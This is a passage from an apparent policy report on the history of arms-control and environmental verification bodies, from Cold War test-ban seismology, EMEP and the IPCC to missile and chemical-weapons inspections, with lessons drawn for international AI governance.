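It is harder to say whether the Agency made the treaty more likely. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes safeguards as vital to the treaty, but that concerns how the treaty works, not why states signed it. The superpowers had strong reasons to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, particularly after China's first test in 1964. Nobody had planned the Agency's new role, and officials had at first regarded its safeguards as a temporary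 measure until states reached a disarmament agreement. The best-supported claim is only that the Agency made the treaty quicker to put into practice.

### The experts' conference of 1958

The test-ban talks began with an open dispute over whether the ban or the means of checking it should come first. Public alarm over radioactive fallout had grown after a 1954 American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed a member of its crew. Richards and Zavales (1996) describe the positions that followed in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (comprehensive test-ban treaty). The Soviet Union wanted states to stop and outlaw testing before they set up any control system, arguing that inspections without a prior treaty commitment would help American spies. The United States wanted controls in place before it signed, because it feared that a closed society could test in secret and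 pull ahead.

In 1957 the Soviet Union unexpectedly agreed to control posts on its territory before any treaty, and to a temporary halt in testing. It also accepted a British suggestion to have technical groups study how to monitor a ban. In March 1958 it announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too, which put Washington under heavy political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. Eisenhower proposed a meeting of experts. Khrushchev first objected that a ban was a political matter, but then accepted.

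The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scoville recounts in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that a single Western team of Americans, Britons, French and Canadians faced four delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. Soviet officials thought the experts were settling the details of a treaty that was bound to follow, while American officials thought the experts were finding out whether a treaty was feasible.

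The experts agreed fairly easily about tests in the air and the sea, which produce sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. Underground tests were much harder. A deep explosion may release no debris, which leaves only seismic waves to detect, and earthquakes produce those too. The experts had data from just one fully contained underground explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT).

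At this stage the seismologists accepted one way of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the first movement of the ground should be upward at every distant station. In an earthquake, some stations should record a first movement downward. The method needs clear recordings from several stations, so the smaller the explosions governments want to identify, the larger the network must be.

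Soviet experts proposed 100 to 110 control posts and argued that existing earthquake stations would be enough for underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of ten ships and 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismic stations. He expected this network to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining earthquakes, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

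The conference recommended a network based on Penney's plan. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* gave the total as 170 to 180 posts, which matches Penney's figures if ships are included. The experts did not settle who would decide when to inspect. Western delegates wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide case by case, with each member holding a veto.

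The conference did get political talks started. The day after it ended, Eisenhower proposed that negotiations begin on 31 October and offered to suspend American tests for a year. Public pressure would probably have led to some negotiation anyway, but the experts' agreement made it awkward for either government to refuse.

### How the estimates collapsed

In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada, in the Hardtack II series. On 5 January 1959 its chief negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the new data had weakened the experts' conclusions. The first movement of the ground was harder to read than they had assumed, and there seemed to be many more earthquakes similar in strength to any given explosion. The planned network would identify 90 per cent of events only at about 20 kilotons instead of five.

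American officials trusted these findings. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that one of the scientists who had led the Western side in Geneva told them the new data were considerably more reliable than those from Rainier. Later that month, the British prime minister told Parliament that new information cast doubt on the proposed system's ability to detect small underground tests (Hansard, 1959).

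Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then gave Congress estimates that turned out to be far too pessimistic. Richards and Zavales compare them with what seismologists found later.

| Quantity | Romney's figure in 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year worldwide of magnitude 4 or above | About 20,000 | About 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude that a dense global network could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
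| Earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that seismologists could not tell from a 5-kiloton explosion | 100 to 500 | About zero |

A mistake about the relation between seismic magnitude and explosive yield made matters worse. Romney apparently used the formula m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. By that formula, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 19 kilotons. Seismologists reported in 1981 that the relation for the Nevada test site was closer to m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, which gives about 10 kilotons. For the main Soviet test site, in East Kazakhstan, a 1992 study gave m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, which gives 2.5 kilotons. A network that could identify events of magnitude 4.75 would therefore have identified Soviet explosions about an eighth as large as American officials believed it could.

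Another American theory did more damage to the talks. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, which might reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 300. An official American panel put the reduction at a factor of about ten. Soviet delegates wanted to know why a country serious about a ban would spend money on ways to evade it.

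The panel also recommended raising funding for seismology to roughly $18 million, and the government began to spend at that level. American support for the basic science had been about $0.7 million a year. Part of the new money paid for a standard network of about 125 seismograph stations, most of them outside the United States. The stations recorded earthquakes as well as explosions, and their data helped geologists work out how the continents move. Many countries therefore took part in the network without having agreed to a test ban, much as others had admitted the Agency's inspectors in order to get reactors.

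### Talks stall over inspections

From 1960 the negotiators argued mainly about numbers. The United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, with about twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold on condition that states also suspended smaller tests, but later offered only three inspections. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections and Khrushchev offered two or three.

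Better data had meanwhile made the gap look less important. By 1962 American scientists had cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and they expected to be unable to identify only 10 to 15 events a year. The two sides still did not reach a deal, and Kennedy also doubted that the Senate would approve a comprehensive ban even if he and Khrushchev agreed on a number.

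In July 1963 the American, British and Soviet governments stopped trying to include underground tests in a ban. After ten days of talks in Moscow, their negotiators finished a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty created no verifying institution and did not mention verification. Each state would check on the others, without their help, using *national technical means* (its own satellites, sensors and intelligence). Over the next three decades, states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

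Richards and Zavales conclude that the perceived weakness of seismology contributed strongly to preventing a comprehensive test ban. By their account, seismic monitoring had reached the level the United States wanted in 1963 by the end of the 1960s. The network proposed in 1958 would have performed about ten times better than that if it had been built. This strongly supports building verification systems early, because a few years of real recordings could have corrected the errors that made a ban look impossible to police. But governments would have had to agree to host the monitoring posts before agreeing on anything else.

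Events after the 1960s point the other way. Once seismologists could meet the old standard, governments still took almost thirty years to conclude a comprehensive ban. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* reports that in July 1982 the Reagan administration announced it would not resume the test-ban talks, again giving a lack of confidence in verification as the main reason. Inadequate methods were a real obstacle in 1959, but by 1982 the more important one was probably that governments wanted to keep testing. Gleason found the same problem in the stalled talks on space weapons.

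### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists continued to meet on the subject, but at first only occasionally. After a meeting in Geneva in July 1973, two young Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that such meetings would not lead to anything concrete. They proposed a permanent process with a clear mandate, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), an account by a long-serving Italian member of what became the Group of Scientific Experts. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, created the group on 22 July 1976 to specify an international system for detecting, locating and identifying seismic events.

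#### A mandate that excluded the political question

In 1958 governments asked technical experts whether a given ability to detect tests was good enough, which was partly a political question. Under Sweden's proposal, in the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1976), the group would work out what a system could detect but would not assess whether that was adequate for verifying a ban. States could therefore take part without accepting that any system was adequate.

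These terms made it easy to join. The British delegate supported the proposal at the same meeting where he argued that seismic detection might sometimes miss an explosion of up to 50 kilotons. Britain could help design the system without giving up any of its objections to a treaty. But the limits also gave the group no say in the dispute that was holding up the treaty. The group was also confined to seismology for political reasons, although a full verification system would need other methods too.

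The group had members from both sides of the Cold War. By 1984 experts from thirty states had taken part under the mandate then in force, including the United States, the Soviet Union, both German states, Poland, India and Kenya, and China had observed, according to the group's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1984), as the forum was by then called. A progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986) listed five study groups, three of which had one leader from a Western country and one from a communist country. For example, a Canadian and an East German led the work on station networks.

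The group met in Geneva for four weeks a year and had only two chairmen in two decades. In *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, Dahlman (2013), the second chairman, credits this continuity for much of the group's success. He also stresses that hundreds of people in national institutions did most of the work between meetings.

#### A system built from national centres

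By 1978 the group had a basic design. More than fifty stations around the world would record seismic waves, and each participating country would collect the recordings from its own stations. In the early trials, analysts measured when each signal arrived and how strong it was. A national data centre sent these measurements by telex in a standard bulletin, over the network that weather services used. International data centres would combine the bulletins, work out where and when each event had happened, and send the results back to everyone. A government that wanted a closer look at an event could ask for the full recordings.

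The 1984 report describes the exchange as a way to help states with their own national verification. Each government would draw its own conclusions from the shared data, and the international centres would not accuse anyone of testing. This fitted the limited mandate and kept the international part small. National laboratories owned the equipment and paid the staff, much as the AI safety institutes now do for their joint work. The drawback was that the group could use only the stations that governments chose to offer.

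#### Three worldwide tests

The group tested parts of the system in many small experiments and three large ones. According to Console and Dahlman, the large tests became more ambitious as communications improved.

| Test | Participants | Data exchanged | International centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Measurements taken from recordings | Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
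| 1991 | Similar to 1984 | Measurements and full digital recordings | The same three and Canberra |
| January 1995 to early 2000 | 50 to 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | Continuous digital data from primary stations, with more on request from auxiliary ones | One, near Washington |

The first test mainly showed that the procedures worked. According to the fourth report of the Conference on Disarmament's ad hoc group of scientific experts, *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), 27 countries had planned to take part, and ten more expressed interest after the group appealed for wider participation. But the stations were spread very unevenly around the world. Africa and South America had too few good ones, a problem already noted in the 1984 report. As a result, the test did not use every communication link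 that a worldwide system would need, and it processed fewer events than the full system would.

The 1991 test showed that countries could exchange complete digital recordings by satellite and computer links. It also led the group to replace the several international centres with one and to divide the network into about fifty primary stations, which would send data continuously, and about a hundred auxiliary stations, which would send it on request.

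In the third test, staff from many countries ran a prototype of that centre in Arlington, Virginia. Their daily bulletins eventually listed 99,212 events. Console says over fifty nations took part, while Dahlman says sixty. All three tests relied mainly on natural earthquakes, so they were better evidence that the system could process data than that it could catch a state trying to hide an explosion.

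#### Did the group bring the treaty closer?

The same 1986 progress report records a disagreement that resembles the misunderstanding of 1958. Some delegations regarded the group's work as organically linked to progress on a treaty, while others considered such matters outside its technical responsibilities. The experts carried on, and Dahlman writes that their work was neither a substitute for negotiations nor a commitment to begin them.

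*Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) goes further and credits the group with keeping the idea of a comprehensive ban alive when there was little or no political support for it. That is plausible, though much of the favourable testimony comes from former members. There is also little sign that governments used the group to avoid a treaty. A comprehensive ban had already been stalled for thirteen years when the group first met, and governments that wanted to keep testing had other excuses.

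Negotiations took place between 1994 and 1996, after the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union and the United States had suspended their tests. The group did not bring about those changes, but when they came, negotiators could begin with a tested design.

### From the group's design to the Vienna network

The seismic part of the monitoring network under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty closely follows the group's plan, with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations. Richards and Zavales point out that the total of 170 matches a 1960 design that drew on Penney's proposal. The network also includes stations that detect sound waves in the oceans, detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material.

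Comparing these methods gives a rough idea of how much the early work helped. Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, wrote during the negotiations that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four technologies, largely because of the group. Dahlman recalls that the detection of low-frequency sound and of radioactive noble gases was still at a very early stage when states negotiated the treaty. Both advanced considerably afterwards. Twenty years of preparation had evidently put seismology ahead, although it was also the older science and had received generous funding since 1959. States signed the treaty even though the other methods were less developed.

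The transfer to a treaty body was unusually smooth. In 1996 the signatories established a *preparatory commission*, a temporary organisation that builds a treaty's verifier between signature and entry into force. The commission, based in Vienna and generally known as the CTBTO, has the main tasks of promoting the treaty and preparing the verification system (CTBTO, 2025). Staff in Arlington kept the prototype centre running until the new centre could take over, and by early 2002 they had transferred its software. Console notes that many of the group's members went on to work for the commission or to represent their governments there. The commission also kept the group's design, but the group itself did not continue after its last meeting in August 1996.

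The commission has been temporary for thirty years because the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Much of the permanent structure therefore exists only in the treaty's text, including the 51-member Executive Council that Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty* (2026) describes.

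The monitoring network operates anyway. In October 2006, the still incomplete network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. The experts of 1958 had hoped to identify most events of five kilotons or more. About two weeks after the test, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon from it. The network also detected North Korea's five later tests, the last in September 2017.

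But the commission cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected test. The International Group on Global Security's *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists on-site inspections among the benefits of entry into force. Inspections matter when other evidence is incomplete. After North Korea's second test, in 2009, the stations recorded a clear seismic signal, but the network found no radioactive gas to confirm that the explosion was nuclear. North Korea had announced the test, so few people doubted it. A government that denied testing would be much harder to confront without a visit to the site, and the negotiators of the early 1960s had failed to agree on that kind of access.

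The network also hasn't persuaded every government to ratify the treaty. Concerns about verification were key to the US Senate's rejection of it in 1999, according to Woo and Hoell in *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force*. By then, the third worldwide monitoring test had been running for more than four years. The network has since grown and detected six nuclear explosions, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

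## Case histories: environmental monitoring bodies that came before the treaty

Seismologists designed their network to detect violations of a treaty that did not yet exist. Scientists who worked ahead of environmental treaties mostly had to get governments to agree on the facts instead.

An *assessment body* reviews the evidence about a problem, such as whether the ozone layer is thinning and which chemicals are responsible. Its members can work largely from published research, and no government has to admit an inspector. A verifier must find out whether a particular government has cut its output of those chemicals as promised, and that government may have reasons to hide the answer. Scientific bodies preceded the treaties on air pollution, ozone and climate, but only the air-pollution programme came close to checking on states.

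### Tracing sulphur across Europe

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued in a newspaper that sulphur dioxide from across Europe was making rain and lakes more acidic. Sweden took the matter to the OECD, an organisation of mostly Western industrial countries, where many officials thought sulphur was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the Swedish delegate won them over by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had already crossed continents.

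An eleven-country OECD study then confirmed in 1977 that sulphur travelled long distances, but it covered only Western Europe. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement between the Eastern and Western blocs, had briefly mentioned air pollution, which gave officials a reason to work on it together. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), to which both blocs belonged, created the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP). Its steering body first met on 31 August 1977, according to *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004), a history written by participants.

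EMEP both measured pollution and calculated where it came from. National laboratories sampled air and rain at rural stations, away from local chimneys, and a centre in Norway compared the laboratories' methods so that their results would be comparable. Governments reported how much sulphur they emitted. Modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow then used weather data to track the polluted air and estimate how the sulphur changed chemically on the way and how much fell in each place. They added up the results in a table with a row for each receiving country and a column for each emitting country. Scientists on the OECD study had called their early versions of this table "blame matrices".

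EMEP's figures for 2000, which Sliggers and Kakebeeke reprint, give these results for four countries.

| Receiving country | Sulphur deposited (tonnes) | Share from its own emissions | Largest source among other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 74,300 | 5% | Britain (13,300 tonnes) |
| Sweden | 157,000 | 7% | Poland (27,600 tonnes) |
| Germany | 346,200 | 47% | France (33,300 tonnes) |
| Britain | 191,700 | 68% | Spain (7,200 tonnes) |

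Norway would still have received 95 per cent of this sulphur if it had closed all its own chimneys. Britain received most of its sulphur from its own chimneys and almost none from Norway, so it would have paid for cuts that partly benefited other countries. Unsurprisingly, Norway pushed for a treaty and Britain resisted.

Soviet officials would not report how much sulphur came from each square of the modellers' grid, because a map of emissions would also have shown where Soviet industry was. Instead, they offered to calculate in Moscow how much pollution crossed their western border, and to share only that. This is an example of the trade-off between monitoring and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. The compromise kept the Soviet Union in the programme, but other governments had to take much of the Soviet calculation on trust.

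### From a monitoring programme to binding cuts

EMEP's preliminary results arrived at the end of 1978, while governments were still arguing about whether to have a convention. British delegates had questioned whether acid rain really crossed borders. Valentin Sokolovsky, a Soviet official involved in the talks, writes in *Clearing the Air* that the results put them in a difficult position. He is hardly a neutral witness, since the Soviet government badly wanted a convention to sign at a high-level East-West meeting.

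The parties to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution took over the programme as it stood. In Article 9, printed in English in the East German law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1983), they stress the need to implement the "existing" programme. The drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had adopted the Agency's safeguards in much the same way. But the Convention's parties promised only to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it as far as possible, which left governments free to carry on much as before.

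EMEP was also short of money. The UN Environment Programme had paid part of its costs, but that support was due to end in 1984, and voluntary contributions had not covered the work plan. UNECE's *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1984) required parties within the area EMEP covered to contribute every year to its international centres, while they continued to pay for their own stations. On the scale that applied from 1995, Russia owed about 21 per cent of the total, Germany 18 per cent and Norway 1 per cent. EMEP's troubles support the worry that a body without a treaty behind it will struggle for funds. However, governments solved the problem with this separate funding agreement, which they signed nine months before they agreed to cut any emissions.

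The United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1985), signed in Helsinki in July 1985, required parties to cut either their yearly sulphur emissions or the amount crossing their borders by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. The second option was included to suit the Soviet Union. Each party would report its own emissions, and EMEP would calculate every year where the sulphur had gone. Hansard (1985), the record of the British Parliament, lists 21 signatories, which did not include Britain, Poland or the United States.

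Nordic governments proposed the figure of 30 per cent in 1983, mainly to start a discussion, and it did not come from EMEP's data. Dieter Jost, a German negotiator, recalls that a very simple calculation about fitting filters to power stations convinced officials at a conference in Munich in 1984.

West Germany had changed sides by then because its public feared for the forests. From 1982 the press ran many pictures of dying trees, although Grennfelt and colleagues note that the alarms were often exaggerated and that researchers struggled to show that acid deposition was the only cause. The Soviet Union could support the target at little cost because it was already switching power stations to gas and planned to cut emissions in its European territory by at least 43 per cent. Lars Björkbom, a Swedish official who later chaired the convention's strategy group, suspects that Moscow also hoped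 to divide NATO when the planned deployment of American missiles was angering Green voters in West Germany.

All the parties met the target, and together they cut emissions by more than half. But some countries outside the protocol made similar cuts, and the collapse of East European industry around 1990 accounts for part of the fall. EMEP had more influence on the terms of the next sulphur protocol, in 1994. Negotiators began with *critical loads*, the amounts of deposition that ecosystems could take without damage. They then used a model of how pollution moved between countries and how much it would cost to reduce, to find the cheapest set of national cuts that would protect those ecosystems to an agreed degree.

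### Could EMEP have caught a cheat?

A government that cheated on a small scale would probably have got away with it. In *Monitoring and Verification in the European Air Pollution Regime*, di Primio (1996) concluded that EMEP's data were necessary but not sufficient for verifying compliance. The modellers used governments' own emissions reports as inputs, so a false report would also distort the calculations. EMEP's centres were national laboratories, and no international body had the power to set up its own stations inside a country.

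The measurements still offered some protection against large lies. If a government had reported a big cut that it hadn't made, stations downwind would have kept recording more sulphur than the models predicted. Tørseth, Aas and colleagues (2012), in *Introduction to the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP)*, found that sulphur in air and rain had fallen by 70 to 90 per cent since 1980, which corresponds well with the cuts that governments reported and makes large-scale false reporting unlikely. But a discrepancy of a few percentage points in one country would be hard to distinguish from the effects of weather and model errors.

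EMEP also had an advantage that an AI verifier would mostly lack. Sulphur drifts across borders, so Norwegian scientists could measure British pollution without leaving Norway, whereas evidence about how a developer trained a model stays largely inside the developer's data centres.

Governments added checks on one another only after they had made commitments. In 1997, twenty years after EMEP began, they set up a committee to review compliance (UNECE, *Protecting the Air We Breathe*, 2019). EMEP's emissions centre now tests every national report for completeness and consistency, and examines selected ones in depth (CEIP, 2024). Di Primio thinks this kind of checking developed because the parties wanted to know whether others were keeping their promises. His explanation fits the argument that a verifier needs an obligation to exist before it can check compliance.

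### The ozone committee

In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Experts from governments and international organisations met in Washington and adopted UNEP's *World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer* (1977). UNEP then created the Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer to review the plan's progress. Munn (1978) reported on the committee's opening session, held in November 1977, in *First Meeting of the UNEP Coordinating Committee on the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*.

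According to NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*, the committee's members came from UN agencies, non-governmental organisations and countries with large research programmes, and industry challenged the scientists' hypotheses. The committee was an assessment body. National agencies did most of the measuring, and there was no international limit on CFCs to verify.

Progress was slow, by UNEP's own account. *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the ozone treaties, dates the decision to negotiate to 1981 and the first specific proposal to control CFCs to 1983. Governments adopted the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* in March 1985. They acknowledged the World Plan of Action in its preamble and agreed to cooperate on research, monitoring and information exchange, but set no limit on CFCs. Unlike EMEP, the committee did not become part of the treaty's institutions,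 and the parties later appointed their own assessment panels.

Binding cuts followed in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, and events outside the committee strongly influenced them. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Manufacturers were starting to see a market for substitutes. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans, and American companies did not want foreign competitors to escape further limits.

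Scientists had not settled the cause of the Antarctic ozone loss when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Governments therefore accepted costly limits based partly on a chemical theory, and ten years of shared assessment probably made that easier. Checking compliance was separate from assessing the science. Parties report their own production and trade in the controlled chemicals, and they did not agree on procedures for dealing with non-compliance until 1992.

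### The climate panel

UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its scientists review published research, and governments approve the summaries line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown. The panel does not run monitoring stations or check on any government.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had a quick effect on diplomacy. It published its first report in 1990, and the UN General Assembly noted the findings and decided that same year to start negotiating a convention, according to the IPCC's *Timeline* (2023). Governments signed the convention in June 1992. But climate change had become a political issue before the panel wrote anything. The Center for Climate & Security (2018) cites two events from 1988: NASA scientist James Hansen's testimony to the US Senate and an international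 conference in Toronto on the changing atmosphere.

The parties to the convention used the panel's reports as their shared account of the science. They also adopted its methods for counting national emissions, which are the closest the panel comes to verification. A common method makes countries' figures comparable, but as di Primio pointed out about sulphur, it doesn't show whether countries report them honestly.

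The convention set no binding numerical limit on emissions. Industrial countries accepted only the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. In Berlin in 1995, governments began the process that led to binding commitments, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* explains.

### Does agreement on the facts lead to commitments?

Sceptics can point out that the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited only industrial countries' emissions, and that the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government chooses its own target and has no legal duty to reach it. The world now emits over 50 per cent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990. Yet Physics World judged that the panel had plainly succeeded in its original task of giving the world a clear scientific view. If governments still promise little after scientists have done that job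 well for decades, something other than disagreement about the facts must be holding them back.

Cost is the most obvious explanation. A small number of companies made CFCs, and power stations could filter out sulphur, but whole economies ran on fossil fuels. The British position on sulphur also fits this explanation. Björkbom writes that British resistance disappeared after the government had defeated the coal miners' union and could deregulate the energy industry. By then, the blame matrices had been available for years. Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers, but governments expect far greater economic and military benefits from it.

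We shouldn't expect scientific consensus to produce an environmental agreement by itself. Willem Kakebeeke, a Dutch negotiator, lists it as one of six conditions for such an agreement, along with conditions such as accepted leadership and affordable measures. A scientific body, or an epistemic community in Haas's sense, can supply that consensus and so remove one reason for governments to delay. When West Germany changed its position on sulphur, scientists had already established that pollution crossed borders, and a working group prepared the 1985 protocol in about half a year. The benefit was real but modest, since a flat cut of 30 per cent needed very little data. All three bodies were followed by a treaty, so their histories can't show how often such bodies fail to lead to one.

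AI already has two assessment bodies of this type. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. A second edition followed in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and its 40 members will serve until February 2029 and report every year, according to Minkara, writing for the UN. The assembly approved the members 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its role is "scientific rather than regulatory" (UN News, 2026), and it has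 no authority to inspect models or data centres.

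## Case histories: treaties that created their own inspectors, or none

Governments have sometimes signed a treaty first and built the inspectorate afterwards. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for missiles in 1987, Argentina and Brazil for nuclear material in 1991, and 130 governments for chemical weapons in 1993. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspectors and still has none.

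One possible explanation is that signing the treaty first works only when someone has already developed and tested the inspection methods. If so, governments that want an AI treaty can't leave the technical work until after they sign. We can roughly test this across the four cases by comparing which methods existed before each signing with how long states were then bound by the treaty before anyone could check their compliance.

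### Missile inspectors in seven months

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles on 8 December 1987. They agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each side inspect the other's bases. The United States had no organisation to carry out the inspections. On 15 January 1988 Reagan ordered the Defense Department to set up the On-Site Inspection Agency, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, part of an official history of the inspections. Its first staff of about 40 moved into temporary offices in February. The treaty entered into force on 1 June, and a month later American inspectors were at a missile base in Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus.

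The inspectors' first task was to check each side's declared inventory. In 60 days, American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 sites and Soviet teams made 31 inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Together they counted 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items. One team from each side also measured and weighed an example of every type of missile, so that later inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) lists 851 inspections by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successor states over the full 13 years of inspections. By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

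#### Why two states could move so fast

Because the treaty had only two parties, each could inspect the other using its own employees. They didn't have to choose a headquarters, divide a budget among dozens of members or hire inspectors from every region. Ratification needed only two governments and took less than six months.

Both sides already employed most of the people they needed. American planners expected to need up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They put the new agency in the Defense Department, which had 3.3 million people to draw on, rather than in the government's specialist arms control agency, which had 188. The armed forces could supply Russian speakers and officers who had commanded missile units. Roland Lajoie, the agency's first director, had led the American military liaison mission in Berlin and served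 as an attaché in the Soviet Union. His Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Medvedev, had helped prepare the treaty documents in Geneva.

Missiles are also easy to inspect compared with most things governments want to limit. They are large, the treaty listed the 130 Soviet and 31 American sites where they were located, and inspectors could do much of their work with a tape measure and scales.

The two governments had very little experience of inspecting each other. Under the Stockholm Document, a 1986 agreement among 35 states, small teams of officers could visit large military exercises at short notice. They made only five such visits in 1987, and the United States made one of them. Most of the rehearsal for the missile treaty therefore took place after the leaders had signed. In the spring of 1988 the American agency held mock inspections at all 31 American sites. Senior staff wanted to postpone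 these because some team leaders were unavailable, but Lajoie insisted on going ahead. American and Soviet officials also held three rounds of technical talks and settled more than a hundred practical questions, such as which route inspectors would fly and what equipment they could carry.

The one problem that required new technology took longer to solve. The factory at Votkinsk that had assembled the banned SS-20 was now assembling a permitted missile that looked similar from outside. Up to 30 Americans watched its gates from July 1988. But the machine that would let them see inside a closed missile canister did not start operating until early 1990. Negotiators had relied on this machine to protect Soviet secrets.

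#### The gap at the end

Inspections began only one month after this treaty took effect. During that month, states had each other's declared inventories and could compare them with satellite images.

A much longer gap opened on 31 May 2001, when the right to inspect ended even though the ban was permanent. After that, each side relied on its own satellites and intelligence. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty over the dispute. Continued inspections might not have prevented this, since inspectors could visit only declared sites and Russia would hardly have declared a secret missile. But they would at least have given the two governments a regular way to examine some of the evidence together.

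### Twenty years of chemistry before the chemical inspectorate

The Chemical Weapons Convention came before its verifying institution, but scientists had started work on the inspection methods two decades before governments signed it in January 1993. The treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors began work in 1997.

They had time because the negotiations were slow. Diplomats in Geneva took up biological and chemical weapons in 1968, began dedicated work on a chemical treaty in 1980, and adopted a text only in 1992, according to an OPCW fact sheet (2020).

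#### Learning to identify the chemicals

An inspector who takes a sample from a storage tank has to find out what is in it, and rival governments have to believe the answer. Finland started a research project on this in 1973. In 1994 the project became an institute called VERIFIN, which is now part of the University of Helsinki and gets most of its money from the Finnish foreign ministry. According to the university, only military laboratories had previously done this kind of research. The Finnish chemists published their results, so scientists elsewhere could repeat the work and look for mistakes.

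Between 1977 and 1994, Finnish researchers produced 22 volumes on methods of analysis, reference data and training, known as the Blue Books for the colour of their covers. VERIFIN's *Blue Book* notes that the researchers published them at the Geneva negotiations, where delegates could use them while drafting the treaty. Finland had no chemical weapons of its own, which probably made it easier for both blocs to accept its help.

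A method that works in one laboratory may give different answers in another, so organisers send matching samples to laboratories in several countries and compare the results. In June 1992, seven months before the signing, Finland gave negotiators a report on such a test. The chemists used samples made to resemble those from a military facility, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 19 June 1992 from the Permanent Representative of Finland* (1992).

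#### Practising the inspections

Governments also rehearsed the visits. The most sensitive type was the *challenge inspection*, a visit at short notice to any site where another party suspects a violation. Britain began practising these at its own military sites in the late 1980s. Records of the Conference on Disarmament show that Spain reported on a trial challenge inspection in June 1992.

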